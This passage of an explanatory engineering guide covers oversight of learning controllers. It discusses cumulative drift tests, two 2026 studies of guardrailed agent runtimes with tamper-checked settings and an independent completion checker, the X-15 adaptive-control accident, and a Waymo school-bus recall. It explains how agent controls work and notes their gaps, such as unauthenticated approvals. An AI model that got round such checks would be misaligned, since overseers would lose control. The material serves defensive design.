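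margin after n updates = 100 cm × 0.99ⁿ

| Updates | Margin | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 cm | 1%, passes | 1%, passes |
| 5 | 95.1 cm | 1%, passes | 4.9%, passes |
| 6 | 94.1 cm | 1%, passes | 5.9%, fails |
| 50 | 60.5 cm | 1%, passes | 39.5%, fails |

A test against the previous version would pass all 50 updates and leave about 60% of the margin. A program that retrained daily would reach that point in seven weeks. A test against the approved version would stop the decline at the sixth update. It also works better when measurements are imprecise. A simulator that measures the margin only to within 2% cannot reliably detect a single 1% loss, but it can easily detect a total loss of 10%.

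The learning program must not be able to change the baseline. People may approve a new baseline after a major improvement, but they should keep the original for comparison. Engineers should also run the approved version on recent storms. If its margin has shrunk too, the cause is probably heavier rain or worn pumps, and reverting the update will not help.

Choosing the best of many versions creates another error. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and chance shifts each measured margin by about 2 centimetres. The version with the largest measured margin will look almost 4 centimetres better than it is, so engineers should test it again on storms that were not used to choose it.

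### Two studies of software agents

Two 2026 studies built such restrictions into systems of software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Both separate what the software may change from what people control.

In *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, Ma and Wu (2026) simulated an agent that manages the training of a shirt-folding robot. People set the goal, the computing budget, the evaluation and the conditions for release. The software stores a digital fingerprint of these settings and checks it before every stage to detect alterations. The agent may choose improvements from a fixed list, but ordinary code sets how much each one changes the training and keeps the result within a permitted range.

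With these improvements available, the simulated robot reached its target score in all 50 runs, using an average of 103 hours of computing. Without them, it never reached the target within the 160-hour budget. This shows that an agent can be useful without controlling its own goals, though Ma and Wu had adjusted the simulator so that the robot could reach the target with the permitted improvements. They left the restrictions on in every run, so the experiment does not show what would happen without them.

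They also crashed the software 240 times at chosen points. It recovered the correct result every time, but in 30 cases it sent its planner the same query twice. This was harmless because the planner was a fixed table of rules that always returned the same answer. In a physical plant, repeating a command could be dangerous. If software sends "lower the water by 20 centimetres", crashes, and sends it again, the water drops 40 centimetres. A command that gives the target level, such as "lower the water to 2.5 metres", is safe to repeat.

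The fingerprints do not stop someone with enough access from rewriting the entire history and recalculating every fingerprint, and the software does not verify who gave an approval. Ma and Wu call for five safeguards before any real use: authenticated approvals, copies of audit records outside the system, a canary release, a way to roll back changes and a review of physical safety.

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a runtime in which agents can propose hints and procedures based on past experience, but a person must review each one before it can be reused as guidance. A separate checker, which cannot alter the work, decides whether to accept an agent's claim that a task is complete.

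The checker accepted 99.5% of the completion claims with a recorded outcome, but almost all of the records came from tests and other non-production activity. It blocked eight of the 17 that came from production. The study includes no real rollback and no comparison with a system that lacks the checks. It also does not show whether the ten stored lessons improved later decisions, so the value of human review remains untested.

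The study does provide a good example of shadow mode. A second checker ran without authority and flagged 518 cases as risky, but only two of them should have been blocked. Nguyen and Tran therefore kept it advisory. If a plant had given such a checker control, it would have stopped work needlessly 516 times.

Neither study tested physical equipment, so neither provides a failure rate for a pump or a vehicle. Human review is also harder for such equipment. A person can read a written procedure and notice a bad instruction, but cannot read a neural network's weights in the same way, so the reviewer of a learned controller has to judge the test results and whether the tests covered the right conditions.

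### The X-15 accident

An adaptive controller can hide a problem by compensating for it, and then fail when it can no longer compensate. On 15 November 1967, an American X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only fatal aerospace flight accident involving a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

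The controller adjusted its own gain, the strength of its corrections. It raised the gain until the aircraft's controls were on the verge of oscillating, then held it there by monitoring the size of the oscillation. This let the aircraft respond in much the same way in thick and thin air. Engineers did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics precisely in advance.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight:

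| Minutes and seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Arcing in an experiment's motor disturbs the electrical system, and the data reaching the ground become erratic |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 2:21 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft |
| 2:54 | Ground control tells Adams that the heading is "real good" |
| 3:32 | Adams says the controls feel "squirrelly" |
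| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 4:30 | The adaptive controller starts to oscillate, swinging the control surfaces to their limits |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The electrical disturbance lasted almost three minutes. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams had no reliable control during that time and very probably could not recognise the problem. Ground control had clear signs of a malfunction but kept reassuring Adams. The flight would very likely have been recoverable if controllers had ended the mission when they had those signs.

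NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) helps explain why such a problem is hard to notice. Throughout the programme, pilots generally did not detect failures of electronic components, partly because the controller adjusted its gain to compensate. NASA reasonably counted this as evidence of reliability, since the flights could continue, but it also meant that normal handling did not show that the system was working properly. The report also lists two opposite weaknesses. False signals could lower the gain at a bad moment, making the controller less effective, and the gain could rise so high that the aircraft's motion became unstable.

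By the time the aircraft was oscillating, the adaptive controller was causing the danger. Adams, under an extremely high workload, had switched to a separate manual control stick but had apparently forgotten to disengage the adaptive system. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillations that destroyed the aircraft. In a modern plant, switching to manual control should therefore disconnect the learning program automatically.

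The accident also shows why people should classify a change by what it can affect. The motor that started the disturbance belonged to a probe on its first high-altitude flight. Managers had not required environmental tests for such equipment because they did not consider it critical to flight, but the probe shared an electrical system with flight-critical equipment. Similarly, adding a harmless-looking device to a plant's control network or power supply should prompt someone to check the safety case.

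The adaptive controller had flown 64 times without a loss before the accident. By the same calculation as for other failure-free tests, that record shows only that the chance of losing the aircraft was below about 5% per flight. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in simulation and offered a design that they describe as provably correct (*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*). Even with such a proof, engineers have to monitor whether its assumptions still hold in flight.

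### A recall that did not end the violations

Waymo's vehicles change through software releases that the company approves, so engineers know which version each vehicle runs. The company still had difficulty showing that a correction had worked. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the sequence of events.

The vehicles already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a vehicle stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so testing only the new prediction method could have missed the fault.

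Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and identified the cause. The company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts.

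The violations continued. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are ambiguous because some vehicles did not receive the correction until 17 November, but later cases are clearer. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 by mid-January, which is five more in roughly five or six school weeks, compared with about eight at the earlier rate. The correction may have helped, but the drop could also be chance.

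In one of the January cases, the vehicle stopped correctly but then drove on because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. A check for only the original software fault would have missed this case, so the company should count every time a vehicle passes a stopped school bus, whatever the reason.

NHTSA opened its inquiry into the recall in November 2026. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

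That is encouraging, but citations depend on someone recording the violation. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta relied on witnesses. The months without a citation also include the summer holiday. At the earlier Austin rate of 1.5 violations a week, the chance of two school weeks with none is about 5%, so two such weeks would already suggest an improvement. Showing that Austin now has fewer than one violation per school year would take about three school years without any. Waymo could shorten this by combining data from several cities, provided it can detect violations equally well in all of them.

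While the evidence is incomplete, a company can narrow the conditions in which its vehicles operate. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and that Waymo refused. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company defended its safety record, saying its vehicles have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. A good overall record is a reason to keep the service running, but it doesn't show that the vehicles needed to operate near schools during those few hours.

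Waymo did restrict its service in other cases. In 2026, it limited freeway driving while it developed a correction to keep its vehicles out of closed construction zones, according to an NHTSA recall notice. It also tightened its weather limits after finding that vehicles might drive into standing water, according to another NHTSA notice. Both restrictions reduced the danger before the corrected software was ready. A plant can likewise return to a narrower range of settings until field results show that a correction works.

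### What to record and act on

For each measurement, the owner should decide in advance what result requires action and who may take it. For the tank and the cooling plant, the list could include:

| Measurement | Warning sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback interventions, per storm and per month | Nine in a month, when four are normal | Stop retraining and compare with the approved version |
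| Highest water level in each storm | Above 3.7 m, even though the limit is 4.0 m | Run the tank on the fallback and reopen the safety case |
| Difference between two sensors measuring the same thing | More than 2°F | Recalibrate, then check what the program has learned |
| Requests to loosen a limit | A second request for the same limit within a year | Review the total change since the original limit |
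| Time staff need to stabilise the plant manually | Longer than the plant can safely wait | Train staff and restrict the learning program meanwhile |

If the fallback intervenes four times a month on average and the interventions are independent, nine or more will occur by chance in about 2% of months, so a threshold of nine gives a false alarm about once every four years. Storms arrive in groups, so the rate per storm also matters. A sudden fall in interventions also needs an explanation, because the monitor may have stopped working.

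**Near misses.** The proof for the tank shows that the water cannot rise above 3.7 metres. If the water reaches 3.75 metres, nothing floods, but an assumption in the proof must be false.

**Sensor drift.** A learning program can mask sensor drift, just as the X-15's controller masked failed components. Suppose the error in a chiller's own sensor grows, so that it reads another 0.5°F too low each month. The program learns to lower the chiller's setpoint from 45°F by the same amount, which keeps the water in the main pipe at 45°F. After ten months, the setpoint reaches its minimum of 40°F, and the water begins to warm. Someone watching only the main pipe would see ten normal months and then a sudden fault. Comparing the two sensors would trigger the 2°F warning after about four months. After recalibration, the program needs new data or an earlier model.

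Requests to loosen a limit may each be sensible, but together they can use up the margin. If managers raise the trigger level of the tank's monitor by 0.1 metres three times, the highest possible water level rises from 3.7 to 4.0 metres and no margin remains. The record should show the original limit, the total change, the reason and who approved it. Temporary exceptions should expire automatically. The record should also include refused requests, since repeated requests may mean that a limit is badly written or that staff are under pressure to ignore it.

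**Manual skill.** People lose skills they don't practise, and a reliable program gives operators little reason to run a plant by hand. The loss can go unnoticed until the program and its fallback are both unavailable. If 12 operators take turns running a plant manually for one shift a month, each practises only once a year. With four shifts a month, each would practise every three months. Managers should time how long each operator takes to stabilise the plant and note any mistakes, including in simulations of unusual conditions. Newer staff need particular attention because they may never have run the plant without the program.

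The person on duty must be able to stop retraining, restore an approved version or hand control to the fallback without first proving what went wrong. Returning control to the learning program can wait until engineers have found the cause and tested the fix in the conditions where the problem appeared.
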